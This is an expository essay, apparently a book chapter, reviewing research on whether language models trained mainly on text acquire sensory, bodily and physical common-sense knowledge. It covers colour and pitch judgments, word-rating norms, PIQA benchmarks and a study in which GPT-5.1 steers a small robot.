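
| | Flame | Sunset | Sea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Orange | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Blue | 1 | 1 | 8 |

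If each row is a point with three coordinates, the distance between red and orange is

√[(6 − 5)² + (3 − 5)² + (1 − 0)²] = √6 ≈ 2.4.

The other distances follow in the same way, and we can compare them with the angles between the colours on a standard colour wheel.

| Pair | Distance in the text | Angle on the colour wheel |
|---|---|---|
| Red and orange | 2.4 | 30° |
| Red and blue | 8.8 | 120° |
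| Orange and blue | 9.8 | 150° |

Both columns put the pairs in the same order, and the correlation between them is 0.99, although three pairs are too few for that to mean much. The counts include no measurements of light, but they match the colour wheel because flames and sunsets are red and orange and people mention this when they write. Counts can also mislead. If many of the sentences had been about flags, "red" and "blue" would have seemed more alike than the colours are.

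Learning to predict words has a similar effect to keeping a table of counts, though a language model keeps no such table. Because "red" and "orange" can fill many of the same gaps in sentences, the model predicts better if it represents them with similar numbers. Mukherjee, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations*, cite studies that recovered the coordinates of colours from the internal representations of language models reading colour words.

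A language model can also learn about colour more directly, from the hex codes that web pages use to specify it, such as #FF8000 for a shade of orange. The first two digits give the amount of red, the next two green and the last two blue, so this orange has full red, half as much green and no blue. Because these codes appear in the same files as ordinary sentences, a model can learn which codes go with which words. A text-only model has therefore read a great many measurements of colour, though web pages have no similar codes for smells.

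### Six kinds of sensory judgment

Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, tested three OpenAI models: GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each prompt described the task in two sentences, such as rating how similar two colours are on a scale from 0 to 1. It then gave three example pairs with people's ratings, followed by a new pair with the rating left blank. The researchers collected ten model ratings for each pair, averaged them and correlated the averages with human data. For loudness and taste, the human data came from how often people confused one stimulus with another.

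| Sense or quality | Things compared | Model | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25 tones over two octaves | GPT-4 | 0.92 |
| Loudness | 8 tones | GPT-3.5 | 0.89 |
| Colour | 14 colours | GPT-4 | 0.84 |
| Consonants | 16 recorded speech sounds | GPT-4 | 0.57 |
| Taste | 10 flavours, such as salt and quinine | GPT-3.5 | 0.54 |
| Timbre | 12 musical instruments | GPT-3.5 | 0.42 |

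GPT-4's consonant score is better than it looks, because the human raters also agreed less about consonants. When the researchers split the raters into two groups, the groups' ratings correlated at only 0.63 for consonants, compared with 0.95 for pitch. GPT-4 came close to both figures.

Pitch, loudness and colour have standard numerical scales, which taste and timbre lack. A program can rate tones of 72 and 73 decibels as similar just by comparing the numbers. The lower scores for taste and timbre may therefore better indicate how much sensory information ordinary prose contains.

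Comparing numbers doesn't explain everything about pitch, however. Two notes an octave apart sound alike to Western listeners, although one has twice the frequency of the other. The formula for converting a frequency f into semitones is

p = 12 log₂(f / 440) + 69,

so doubling f adds exactly 12. The models' ratings fell as the notes got further apart but jumped at 12 semitones, as people's do. The researchers plotted GPT-3's ratings so that similar notes lay close together, and the notes formed a spiral with one turn per octave. GPT-4's colour ratings, plotted the same way, formed a colour wheel.

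The models might have recognised the exact frequencies of standard notes, so the researchers shifted each note slightly out of tune. GPT-4's correlation rose to 0.95. But GPT-4 could also have learned about octaves from writing on music theory, much as a blind person learns from others that school buses are yellow. When asked to explain its ratings, it mentioned the octave in 10 of the 13 comparisons where one frequency was double the other.

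### Blue in English and Russian

Russian speakers call darker blues *siniy* and lighter ones *goluboy*, and have no single everyday word for blue. Marjieh and colleagues gave GPT-4 the hex codes of 330 standard colours and asked it to choose a name for each from a list of 15, first in English and then in Russian. They compared its choices with those of 103 English speakers and 51 Russian speakers.

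GPT-4 separated dark blue (*siniy*) from light blue (*goluboy*) when it answered in Russian, as Russian speakers do. It used *siniy* as the main name for 18 of the colours and *goluboy* for 33, while Russian speakers used *siniy* for 29 and *goluboy* for 26. GPT-3.5, which was not trained on images, made a similar distinction. The colour codes were the same in both tests, so the models had learned something about how each language groups colours.

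GPT-4's colour names only partly matched people's. The researchers measured agreement with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when two sets of names group the colours identically and about 0 when they agree only by chance. GPT-4 scored 0.59 in English, while two separate groups of English speakers scored about 0.75 when compared with each other. GPT-4 called 46 colours turquoise, compared with 15 for people. It also did worse when the researchers used a different system of colour coordinates. The notation wouldn't matter to someone who could see the colours, so GPT-4's skill at naming them seems to depend heavily on the colour codes in web pages.

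The results don't settle whether answering in Russian changes how the model represents the colours or only which names it gives them. Psychologists disagree about a similar question in people. Russian speakers distinguish two blues faster when the blues have different names, which suggests that language affects perception itself.

### Colours that go with ideas

People can say how well almost any colour goes with almost any idea, even one with no appearance. Mukherjee and colleagues compared GPT-4 with students who had rated how well 71 colours went with 70 concepts, from "carrot" to "justice". GPT-4 received each colour as a hex code. Its ratings correlated with the students' at 0.71 on average, with a range of 0.08 to 0.93 across concepts. The ratings from two halves of the student group correlated at 0.93.

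Mukherjee and colleagues found no clear difference in GPT-4's results between abstract concepts and things people can see, once they took account of how strongly people favour particular colours for each concept. GPT-4 did well on "love" and "lion", for which people have definite colours in mind, and poorly on "greed" and "bird". Students also agreed less with one another about concepts without definite colours.

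The researchers then used the associations to choose colours for bar charts. They took ratings from GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, and asked 93 people to match four concepts to the bars without a key. People were right 81 per cent of the time. An earlier group was right 66 per cent of the time with colours chosen from human ratings. The groups were different and took part years apart, so this doesn't prove that the model's ratings were better, but they were clearly good enough for choosing chart colours.

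### Ratings for the senses and the body

These studies are mostly about sight and hearing. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) covers all the senses and bodily movement, using two large collections of word ratings. In the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated how pleasant, exciting, large or easy to imagine the meanings of words are, among other features. In the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how much they experience what a word stands for through each of six senses, including sensations inside the body, and through actions of five body parts. The study used about 4,400 words that appear in both collections.

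The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. They received nearly the same instructions as the human raters. An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), tested only the OpenAI models and summarizes the difference most clearly. GPT-3.5's median correlation with people was 0.64 for the features that don't directly concern the senses or movement and 0.35 for those that do. For GPT-4, the figures were 0.77 and 0.57.

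People also disagree with one another, so the 2025 study compared each model with individuals. It counted the cases in which a model matched individual people about as well as they matched one another, or better. Each case is one model on one feature, so four models and seven features, for example, make 28 cases.

| Type of feature | Cases in which the model did as well as a person |
|---|---|
| Not directly sensory or motor | 16 of 28 |
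| Sensory | 4 of 24 |
| Motor | 2 of 20 |

All six of the sensory and motor successes were GPT-4's.

A third analysis tested whether the models' ratings placed the same words close together as people's ratings do. People's ratings, for example, place "pasta" nearer to "noodles" than to "roses". OpenAI's models again did best on the non-sensory features, slightly worse on the sensory ones and much worse on the motor ones. Google's models did about equally badly on the sensory and motor features. The evidence that models know less about the senses and movement than about other features is therefore stronger than the evidence that they always know least about movement.

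Xu's group suggests two explanations for the motor results. People may not write much about how they move, or knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body. Different training text might fill the gap in the first case, so only the second explanation supports the argument for embodiment.

### What images added

Not all of these models learned from text alone, so their successes aren't all evidence about what text can teach.

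| Text alone | Text and images |
|---|---|
| GPT-3, GPT-3.5 | GPT-4, GPT-4V, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.4 |
| PaLM 2 | Gemini |
| Qwen3 | Qwen3-VL |
| Llama 3.1, GPT-OSS, DeepSeek-V3 | Claude, Gemma 3 |

Studies differ on whether GPT-4 was trained only on text. Marjieh's and Xu's groups say it was trained on images, Hauptman's group treated the version it used as text-only, and Mukherjee's group describes GPT-4 both ways. OpenAI has published too little to settle the question, so GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 are safer examples of what a model can learn from text alone.

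Xu and colleagues found large improvements from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 on features related to sight. In the 2023 version of their paper, the correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.76 for visual experience and from 0.26 to 0.91 for how easy something is to imagine, but only from 0.38 to 0.58 for actions of the foot and leg. The closer a feature was to vision in people's ratings, the more it tended to improve. This relationship accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in improvement between the two OpenAI models, but 26 per cent between PaLM 2 and Gemini.

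However, GPT-4 may differ from GPT-3.5 in many ways besides images. Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4 improved on the average of the other models by about as much for pitch, taste and consonants as for colour, and concluded that better text training was the more likely cause. GPT-4 also judged colours about equally well from names (0.79) and from images (0.77). Xu's group reports that DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, did about as well as GPT-4 on the word ratings. If that is right, a model can make much of this improvement without images.

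Mukherjee's group made a better-controlled comparison between two small versions of the open model Qwen, which were the same size and similar in design. The text-only version's colour associations correlated with people's at 0.39, and the image version's at 0.50. But the image version could look at the colours during the test, so its advantage might have come from that as well as from its training.

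Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, see Xu's results as evidence that sight adds something to language, and ask whether the other senses would add more. They suggest testing this with models that process sound or smell. They also point out that language may already contain so much sensory information that nobody can cleanly separate the two.

### Abstract words and the "grounding gap"

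People often explain abstract ideas through things they have seen or felt. "Art" might bring to mind a painting, a concert, a feeling of awe, or a more abstract idea such as creativity. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested whether 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also explain abstract ideas this way.

The researchers repeated two psychology experiments originally run with people. In the first, each model listed four properties or associations for each of 293 abstract nouns, and in the second, five for each of 236 abstract words. Another language model sorted the answers into categories, and manual checks showed that using a model for this hardly affected the results. The first experiment had four categories: sensation and movement, emotions and other inner states, social life, and associations between words.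 If a person answered "painting", "concert", "awe" and "creativity" for "art", half of the answers might count as sensation and movement, a quarter as emotion and a quarter as word association. For each category, the researchers correlated the models' shares with people's across all the words, then averaged the correlations.

The best model scored about 0.37 in the first experiment, where the researchers estimated that two groups of people would score 0.97. In the second, the best model scored about 0.36, against 0.91 for people. The models gave more word associations and fewer emotions than people did. They mentioned sensation and movement about as often, but for different words. They also resembled one another far more than they resembled people.

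Larger models generally did no better. In the first experiment, Llama 3.1 70B scored highest, closely followed by the much smaller Qwen3 8B. Both are text-only. The image version of Qwen3 8B scored 0.27, so images don't seem to have helped.

The gap is real, but comparing a model with a whole group of people makes it look larger. In the second experiment, about 30 people responded to each word, and two such groups would agree at R = 0.91. A standard formula gives the agreement to expect between two individuals:

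r = R / [N − (N − 1)R] = 0.91 / (30 − 29 × 0.91) ≈ 0.25.

One person would then agree with a group's average at about √(0.25 × 0.91), or 0.48. This rough estimate suggests that the best model, at 0.36, was somewhat less typical than an individual person. The model also answered ten times for each word, which should have made its score more stable.

Chlapanis and colleagues argue that the gap is specific to abstract ideas, because the models did better with concrete words. But the models' lists were unlike people's for concrete words too, with scores from 0.29 to 0.53, while people again scored above 0.9.

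### What models can rate, and what their features track

The same models did far better when the researchers told them what to look for, by having them rate 751 nouns on 14 scales such as colour, emotion and movement. Claude Sonnet 4.6's ratings had the highest average correlation with people's, at 0.76. The paper gives two estimates of how closely people agree with each other, 0.89 and 0.78, so the model was fairly close to human agreement by the first estimate and almost equal to it by the second.

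Larger models gave much better sensory ratings, even without images. The smaller Llama 3.1 model scored −0.16 on the sensory scales, while the larger one scored 0.73. Neither had a camera or a body, so the smaller model's failure can't show that sensory ratings need either. Movement ratings didn't reliably improve with model size, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 0.12 on movement, compared with 0.88 on the sensory scales. This fits the weak motor results in Xu's study, although movement was only one of the 14 scales here.

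The researchers also examined the internal activity of two versions of Gemma 3, an open model from Google. They used sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks that break this activity down into many features, each ideally responding to one kind of content. For most of the scales, they found features whose activity had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8 with human ratings. The correlations were weaker for space, quantity and time.

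The researchers then kept some features highly active while the smaller model listed properties. Turning up a social feature raised the share of social answers by 14.7 percentage points, and turning up a feature for inner states raised the share of emotional answers by 9.4 points. Sensory and motor features had smaller effects, of about 5 points each. So these features affect what the model writes, as well as tracking human ratings. But the features also responded to unrelated words, and the researchers treat this part of the study as exploratory.

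The study gives some support to Coelho Mollo and Millière's view that text-trained models can refer to things in the world. But the features carry information about how people describe their experience, which is a less direct link to the world than Coelho Mollo and Millière might want. The study also doesn't test why training produced these features.

### Causes other than a missing body

The difference between listing and rating shows how much a result can depend on the task. A model may have information about emotions but not use it unless asked. Chlapanis's group attributes this to word-prediction training, which rewards learning which words go together. The further training that turns a model into an assistant may also contribute by encouraging it to give definitions rather than mention awe or grief. Researchers could check this by testing versions that haven't had that further training.

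People and models may also have answered different questions. When Xu's group asked the models how much they experienced things through the senses, the models replied that they had no body, so the researchers asked how much human beings experience those things through the senses instead. The models therefore had to predict human experience, while the human raters described their own.

Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, tried to bring a model's ratings of words closer to people's through further training. They started with GPT-4o-mini, which can process images but whose ratings of visual experience had a correlation of −0.08 with people's. After they trained it on human ratings of English words, its ratings of other words had correlations above 0.8 with people's on 7 of the 11 sensory and motor scales.

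A version trained only on Dutch sensory ratings also improved on English words, and improved somewhat on movement, which its training hadn't covered. A model can therefore give much more human-like answers without gaining any senses or limbs, so the original gap is weak evidence that a body is necessary, although people with bodies supplied the ratings.

But the improvement depended on the form of the training. When Wu and colleagues trained the model on questions and answers about the senses instead, it hardly improved at giving ratings, and on five of the scales it didn't improve at all. We would expect someone who had come to understand touch better to use that understanding in both tasks, so the model may have learned mainly how people use the rating scale.

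### Agreement, experience and skill

A high correlation shows that a model can predict what people report, but not that the model experiences anything. A printed table of the Lancaster Norms would match them perfectly, though a table experiences nothing. Some models' training data may also have included the published ratings, although Marjieh's group used newly collected data for pitch and consonants to avoid this.

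*Symbols and grounding in large language models* (2023) argues that if grounded and ungrounded systems show no measurable differences, there is little reason to think grounding matters for the question under study. That is a fair argument about how people's ratings fit together, but Harnad asks what connects words to the world, and he can accept every correlation here without changing his answer. In *Language Writ Large*, he suggests that language on a large scale has constraints of its own, which could make a model's output coherent even though its words lack direct grounding.

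The results count against a strong form of premise 1, that bodily experience leaves no usable trace in writing. They provide less evidence about whether text is an efficient way to learn about the senses. Xu's group cites an estimate that a person would need 20,000 years to read GPT-3's training text, whereas a child can learn what a flower smells like by smelling it once.

Ratings also test very little of what Dreyfus called know-how. A model can correctly rate "skating" as something people do with their legs without being able to predict when a skater will fall, and a good skater may have no idea what rating to give the torso. Tests of physical reasoning measure more directly whether a model can predict what will happen.

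## Physical reasoning in models that have never had a body

*PIQA* (Bisk, Zellers and colleagues, 2019) tested language models' physical common sense with written questions. Each question states a goal and two ways of reaching it, and the model has to pick the better one. One goal is to separate an egg yolk from the white with a water bottle. The right answer is to squeeze the bottle, press it against the yolk and let go, so that suction lifts the yolk. The wrong answer is to keep pushing. In about 60 per cent of the questions the two answers differ by only a word or two, so a model can't do well just by noticing which one is on topic.

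"PIQA: Reasoning about Physical Commonsense in Natural Language" questioned whether text could teach physical common sense, because people seldom write down what everyone knows. For example, few writers have mentioned that a toothpick is a bad tool for applying eyeshadow.

The first results supported them. The models had learned from text alone and then practised on about 16,000 sample questions. RoBERTa did best with 77.1 per cent, followed by GPT with 69.2 and BERT with 66.8. People got 94.9 per cent. Guessing gives 50 per cent, which makes RoBERTa look better than it was. If a test-taker knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses the rest,

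score = k + (1 − k) / 2,

so k was about 54 per cent for RoBERTa and 90 per cent for people. BERT came last partly because the researchers had used it to find and remove questions with giveaway wording, and the questions that remained were especially hard for it.

### Scores above 90 per cent

Models have improved greatly since then. For *Global PIQA* (2025), more than 350 researchers from over 65 countries wrote similar questions in 141 language varieties, although many concern local customs as well as physics. The project has since tested models from 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and some of these commercial systems average over 90 per cent. They learned from images as well as text, so their scores don't show what a model can learn from text alone.

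A high score can come from reading the answers. PIQA has been online for years, and a model that trains on web pages may have come across it. Suppose that a model has memorised 60 per cent of a test's answers and gets 75 per cent of the other questions right. It will score

0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 90 per cent,

but only 75 per cent on new questions of the same difficulty.

The model may also have read the pages behind the questions. Bisk's group gave each question writer a page from Instructables, a website where people post instructions for everything from cooking to car repair. The writer came up with two tasks inspired by the page, then described a right way and a subtly wrong way to do each. Bisk and colleagues noticed that some supposed mistakes were correct answers that took a web search to verify. They thought models trained on enough web pages might eventually beat people.

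Learning the egg trick from instructions is legitimate, since most people who know it also learned it from somebody else. But a model that has read about the trick may not be able to work out one that nobody has described. *Global PIQA* tests this better because its questions are newer and most of the groups wrote theirs entirely by hand, though 29 of the 146 groups took ideas from recipe blogs, DIY pages and similar sources.

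The project also has a set of 103 questions that researchers translated into 131 language varieties. The best commercial system's accuracy is 68 percentage points higher in its best language than in its worst. In Ekpeye, a Nigerian language, no system got more than 33 per cent, and guessing among the four answers gives 25. The physics is the same in every language, so the models probably scored poorly because they couldn't read the questions well enough, not because they lacked common sense.

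In Lingala, spoken mainly in the two Congos, the best score was 92 per cent on the translated questions but only 72 per cent on questions that Lingala speakers had written about their own everyday life. The local questions have only two answers to choose from, so guessing accounts for more of that score. Correcting for guessing as before gives about 89 per cent for the translated questions and 44 per cent for the local ones. The systems could evidently read Lingala but had learned less about how its speakers live. The comparison is rough, because each set has only about 100 questions and the two sets may not be equally hard. The result fits Floridi and colleagues' expectation that borrowed grounding works where people have written a lot and fails gradually elsewhere.

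### Questions about sounds, tastes and shapes

Physical common sense includes knowing what things sound, feel and taste like. In *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025), Yang, Wang and colleagues tested this knowledge in 30 models from 2024 or earlier, comparing those that had learned from images with those that hadn't.

One of the two tasks used 349 sets of three words, such as "small", "little" and "big". A model represents each word as a list of numbers, and the researchers measured how similar two lists are by the cosine of the angle between them:

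cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

The model passes if its numbers for "small" are more similar to those for "little" than to those for "big". Guessing would give 50 per cent. BERT, a text-only model from 2018, had the highest score at 72.21 per cent.

Opposites are hard to tell apart for a model that learns by predicting words, because they fit into the same sentences. When BERT had to complete the sentence "Hummingbirds are the … birds in the world", it gave "largest" a probability of 47 per cent and "smallest" 13 per cent. Spelling and rarity matter too. Models typically placed "sugarless" closer to "sugary" than to "unsweetened", and "dry" closer to "wet" than to "waterless", which is rarely used. A model could make the second mistake and still know that a dry towel is the one to use after a shower.

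The other task had 1,400 multiple-choice questions with four answers each. Some were about hearing, touch, taste and smell, such as whether frying or steaming fish is louder. The rest were about colours, shapes, symbols and the position of the body. Seven graduate students also answered the questions for comparison.

| | All questions, % correct | Visual | Hearing, touch, taste and smell |
|---|---|---|---|
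| People | 86.0 | 85.2 | 88.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.0 | 60.0 | 91.6 |
| Qwen-Max (text only) | 68.7 | 61.1 | 87.9 |
| GPT-4o | 68.5 | 59.5 | 91.0 |
| GPT-3.5 (text only) | 50.5 | 39.5 | 77.9 |

Claude and GPT-4o did slightly better than the students on hearing, touch, taste and smell combined. They did much worse on sight, even though both had been trained on images. Qwen-Max, which had not been trained on images, had the highest score on sight of any model.

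The kind of thinking each question requires probably explains this better than the sense it concerns. To say which fruit has the roughest skin, a model only has to compare facts that people often write down. For many of the visual questions, it has to work out the result of a change, such as rotating a numeral or folding a sheet of paper. In one question that no model got right, a rectangle flips over around its left side, and the model has to say where the bottom edge ends up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly compared this to a door swinging on its hinges, but answered that the bottom edge would be at the top, even though a door's bottom edge stays at the bottom. The model described the movement well but couldn't use that description to predict where the edge would end up.

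Having a body obviously helps with some of these questions. One is whether a person's elbows are higher or lower than their hips when their hands are behind their back. The students took the test online and on their own, so they could have put their hands behind their backs and checked.

Yang and colleagues also trained GPT-4o-mini on some of the questions, and its accuracy on others rose from 58.2 to 79.3 per cent. On questions about the properties of colours it reached 100 per cent, although people scored only 66, so it had probably learned how the question writers classified colours. On shapes, symbols and body positions it averaged 67 per cent, compared with 91 for people. The same kind of training did not significantly change the accuracy of the Qwen2 models.

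### What pictures added

Some developers build a vision-language model by taking a finished language model and training it further on images. Comparing the two versions gives a fairly direct estimate of what the pictures contributed. Yang's group had four such pairs for the multiple-choice questions. (The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters.)

| Original language model | Before image training, % correct | After image training, % correct | Gain, percentage points |
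|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 38.25 | 41.64 | 3.39 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.96 | 45.64 | 2.68 |
| Qwen2-7B | 49.36 | 51.00 | 1.64 |
| Qwen2-72B | 62.32 | 63.89 | 1.57 |

The average gain was 2.32 points, which the researchers describe as no clear advantage. All four models improved, so the benefit may be real, but it is small. The larger text-only Qwen2 scored 13 points higher than the smaller one. On the word task, the two models in four of the five pairs scored within one point of each other. In the fifth pair, BERT scored eight points higher than its image-trained version.

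Training on images raised the larger Qwen2's score on visual questions by only 1.7 points, about the same as its overall gain. If models lacked physical common sense mainly because they can't see, the gain on visual questions should have been much larger.

Captioned photographs are a poor substitute for perception, however. A photograph of a folded sheet doesn't show anyone folding it, and the model can't pick up the sheet to see the other side. Yang's group thinks captioned pictures teach models mostly about the surface appearance of things. How a model learns from pictures may also matter. CLIP, which learned to match images with their captions, scored highest on visual words in the first task, at 75 per cent, but did worse than BERT on words for the other senses. Someone who thinks models need perception can therefore still argue for video, touch or movement, but can't expect ordinary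 pictures to supply it.

### A house inside a light bulb

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys mistakes that researchers have found in language models, including mistakes about the physical world. The examples come from earlier papers and mostly involve older models, so current models may not make all the same mistakes.

In a text-only example, models correctly said that a light bulb in a house isn't bigger than the house. When researchers changed the question to put the house inside the bulb, the models still said that the bulb wasn't bigger. They relied on the usual sizes of bulbs and houses and ignored the arrangement described in the question. A house inside a light bulb is a semantic anomaly, like the stop sign on a billboard.

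In another text example, ChatGPT had to give the acceleration of a teddy bear at the top of its flight after somebody throws it into the air. It gave the right answer, 9.8 metres per second squared downwards, but explained that no net force acts on the bear at that point. By Newton's second law,

a = F / m,

so with no net force the acceleration would be zero. ChatGPT also wrote of a "force of the throw" that keeps acting after the bear has left the hand. Physics students often make the same mistake, despite having thrown things all their lives. Bodily experience teaches people to catch a teddy bear, but it can leave them with a wrong theory of why it falls.

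Song and colleagues call failures of physical common sense in text "fundamental" to current language models because the models have no physical grounding, but that seems too strong. The best systems average over 90 per cent on the translated questions in *Global PIQA*, which cover the properties of objects and how they are arranged in space. That result is hard to reconcile with a limit that no text-based training could remove, though it doesn't prove that a current model would get the light bulb example right.

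The survey's visual examples include asking whether two circles overlap and how many squares are in an image. In a sample of seven such questions, Claude 3 Sonnet got every one wrong, while its successor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got every one right. Seven questions are far too few to measure either model's ability, but the difference is a reason not to treat an old failure as permanent. Other visual problems have lasted longer. In the tests of unusual poses, GPT-5.2 could tell which way an object had turned only when it had turned to the right.

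The survey describes robot plans with steps that are missing, unnecessary, impossible or in the wrong order. A plan for fetching milk might have the robot take out the carton before opening the fridge. The basic weakness is that a model writes its plan one step at a time and may have no way of detecting that an earlier step has failed. According to Song and colleagues, these errors become much less common when the system feeds the results of its actions back to the model.

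### GPT-5.1 steers a robot

Spinelli and Martins (2026), in *Embodied GPT-5.1*, gave a model this kind of feedback. They put GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model trained on text and images, in control of a small robot with two driven wheels, a camera and no touch sensors.

The model received a written mission, such as finding a toy penguin and touching it. The robot took a picture and sent it to the model, which wrote a short explanation of what the picture showed and chose one command: drive forwards or backwards for some number of seconds, or turn by some number of degrees. The robot carried out the command and took another picture, which the model received along with all the earlier pictures and explanations. This cycle continued until the model signalled that it had finished.

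In the touch mission, GPT-5.1 succeeded in four of five trials. In the other, the robot got stuck against a table leg that it couldn't feel. In a harder mission, the robot had to find the penguin and knock it over. The model did both in two of five trials, found the penguin but didn't topple it in one, and never found it in the other two.

In one run, the model kept track of the penguin after losing sight of it. The penguin was slightly to the left when the model drove the robot forwards 60 centimetres, which took the penguin out of view. The model inferred that the penguin was now off to the left and turned the robot 25 degrees that way.

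The geometry is simple. Suppose that the penguin had been 80 centimetres ahead and 15 centimetres to the left. (These distances are invented.) Its direction would have been

arctan(15 / 80) ≈ 11° to the left.

After the robot had moved forwards 60 centimetres, the penguin would have been only 20 centimetres ahead, in the direction

arctan(15 / 20) ≈ 37° to the left.

A camera that sees 30 degrees to each side would have lost the penguin, and a turn of 25 degrees would have brought it back into view. To choose such a turn, the model had to treat the penguin as still there and account for how the robot's own movement had changed the view. The Waymo car in Austin had a similar problem when traffic hid the police officer, and it drove on.

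Later in the same run, the model lost sight of the penguin again, detected another one across the room and went after that instead. It may not have inferred that the first penguin couldn't have moved so far, or it may have changed its target. Spinelli and Martins also suggest that it hadn't detected the distant penguin in the earlier, blurrier pictures.

In the knock-down mission, the model drove the robot into the penguin and reversed 14 centimetres, giving the reason that it was too close to see whether the penguin had fallen. The penguin was still standing, so the model drove the robot into it again, reversed, and detected that it was down. The plan was sensible, but the model carried it out clumsily. It often moved the robot forwards while the penguin was well off to one side, so the robot approached in a spiral instead of turning to face the penguin and driving straight at it.

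### What ten trials can show

Spinelli and Martins call their study exploratory, and they ran only five trials of each mission. Four successes in five trials are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 28 to 99 per cent, and two successes with a rate from about 5 to 85 per cent. They also didn't test any other controller. A simple program that drove towards anything with the toy penguin's colours might have touched the toy just as often, though it wouldn't have backed up to check.

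GPT-5.1 reportedly had no training in a body or a simulated environment, though OpenAI hasn't published enough about the training for outsiders to confirm this. Even if it is true, the model's training data probably included many photographs of rooms taken from floor level and a good deal of text about driving robots. A text-only model couldn't have attempted the task without another system to describe the pictures.

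During the experiment, GPT-5.1 did have a body in the sense that matters here, because it perceived, acted and dealt with the results. The study therefore tests whether an agent has to learn in a body before it can use one, not whether it can manage without one. The successful runs are evidence that it doesn't have to, at least when the task is slow and tolerates mistakes. This counts against premise 2 of the original argument, that know-how comes from perceiving the world and acting in it, but only for a very modest kind of know-how. The spiral approach and the table leg show how much the model still lacked.

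### Learning from recordings and learning by acting

Robot developers increasingly train models on recordings of movement as well as text and pictures. These vision-language-action models, which include Gemini Robotics, turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, argue that such models still learn in the wrong order. Developers usually start with a language model and add images and movement to it, while a child first learns how the world works by acting in it and later learns words for that knowledge.

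By a world model, they mean knowledge of the hidden state of the environment and of how actions change it. In symbols, it gives the probability

P(s′ | s, a)

that the world will go from state s to state s′ if the agent does a. A request to pass a fragile cup carefully draws on several parts of such a model. The robot has to know whether the cup is within reach, how to grip it, and what would happen if it broke.

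A recording shows what followed from the actions that somebody chose, and this can be misleading. Suppose that a model watches people carry 200 cups of coffee. (These numbers are invented.)

| | Cups | Spills |
|---|---|---|
| Full cups, carried slowly | 100 | 2 |
| Half-full cups, carried quickly | 100 | 5 |

A model trained on recordings of people carrying cups might conclude that full cups are less likely to spill. People carry full cups slowly to avoid spilling them, so the recordings contain no full cup carried quickly. A robot could carry one quickly and observe the result. This ability to produce cases missing from the data is the best reason to think that interaction teaches something recordings can't. But text can sometimes fill the same gap. People often tell each other to be careful with a full cup, and a model that has read such warnings has some information about what would happen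 if nobody took care.

Pezzulo and colleagues support their view with evidence from neuroscience. Rats have some brain cells that fire at particular places and others that fire at points on a regular grid, and together they seem to act as a map that the rat updates as it moves. Similar circuits become active in people when they compare fictional characters by competence and popularity. The researchers take this as a sign that abstract thought reuses systems that evolved for moving around.

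Some of their evidence counts against this, however. The grid pattern can appear before an animal has explored anything, and experience then seems to adjust it. In the worm *C. elegans*, the nervous system runs through patterns for moving forwards, reversing and turning even when researchers hold the worm still. So an animal can inherit part of its world model from ancestors that had bodies, like the foal that can walk on the day it is born. Similarly, a language model starts a task with knowledge it got from people's writing.

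Pezzulo and colleagues make an argument about how AI should learn, but they didn't test any AI system. Yang's comparison suggests a way to test their argument. Researchers could give the questions about folded paper and hidden elbows to a language model, a version trained further on video, and a version that had also controlled a robot. If only the last version improved much, that would be good evidence that models learn something from acting that they don't learn from watching.

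### Describing, predicting and acting in time

The example of the full cup also shows why these tests can't stand in for one another. Someone who says that a full cup spills easily has described a physical fact. To predict whether a particular cup will spill, they need to know more. When a cup speeds up or slows down steadily, the surface of the coffee tilts and climbs one side. If the cup has radius r and the coffee is a distance h below the rim, the coffee reaches the rim at an acceleration of

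a = g × h / r,

where g is 9.8 metres per second squared. For a cup with a radius of 4 centimetres and coffee 1 centimetre below the rim, this is about 2.5 metres per second squared. A person walking at 1.5 metres per second who stops within half a second slows down at 3, so the coffee spills. (The formula ignores sloshing, which makes matters worse.)

Carrying the cup is a different task because it requires constant correction, which a language model may have no way of making even if it can state the formula. A waiter watches the surface and corrects the angle of the tray within a fraction of a second, usually without knowing the formula.

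Models do best at describing the physical world. Their high scores on PIQA-style questions and on questions about touch and taste are good evidence that they can learn much of this from text, or from text with pictures. Their predictions are less reliable. A model can apply a formula it has read many times, but the model that compared the rectangle to a door couldn't say where the rectangle's bottom edge would go. GPT-5.1 did better with the hidden penguin, where a rough answer was enough and the next picture would show whether it was right.

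None of these tests required a model to act in time. The robot stood still while GPT-5.1 decided what to do, and the penguin stayed where it was. If a model takes two seconds to answer, a robot moving at 20 centimetres per second will travel 40 centimetres before it gets the answer, and a car at 110 kilometres per hour will travel about 61 metres, slightly more than its stopping distance under hard braking.

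Engineers can avoid some of the delay by dividing the work. In PaLM-SayCan, a Google system from 2022, a language model chooses the next step of a household task and a separate controller moves the robot's arm. The language model can be slow as long as nothing urgent happens between steps. The controller learned to move the arm from robot data and simulation, not from text.

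## Asking language models to judge odd road scenes

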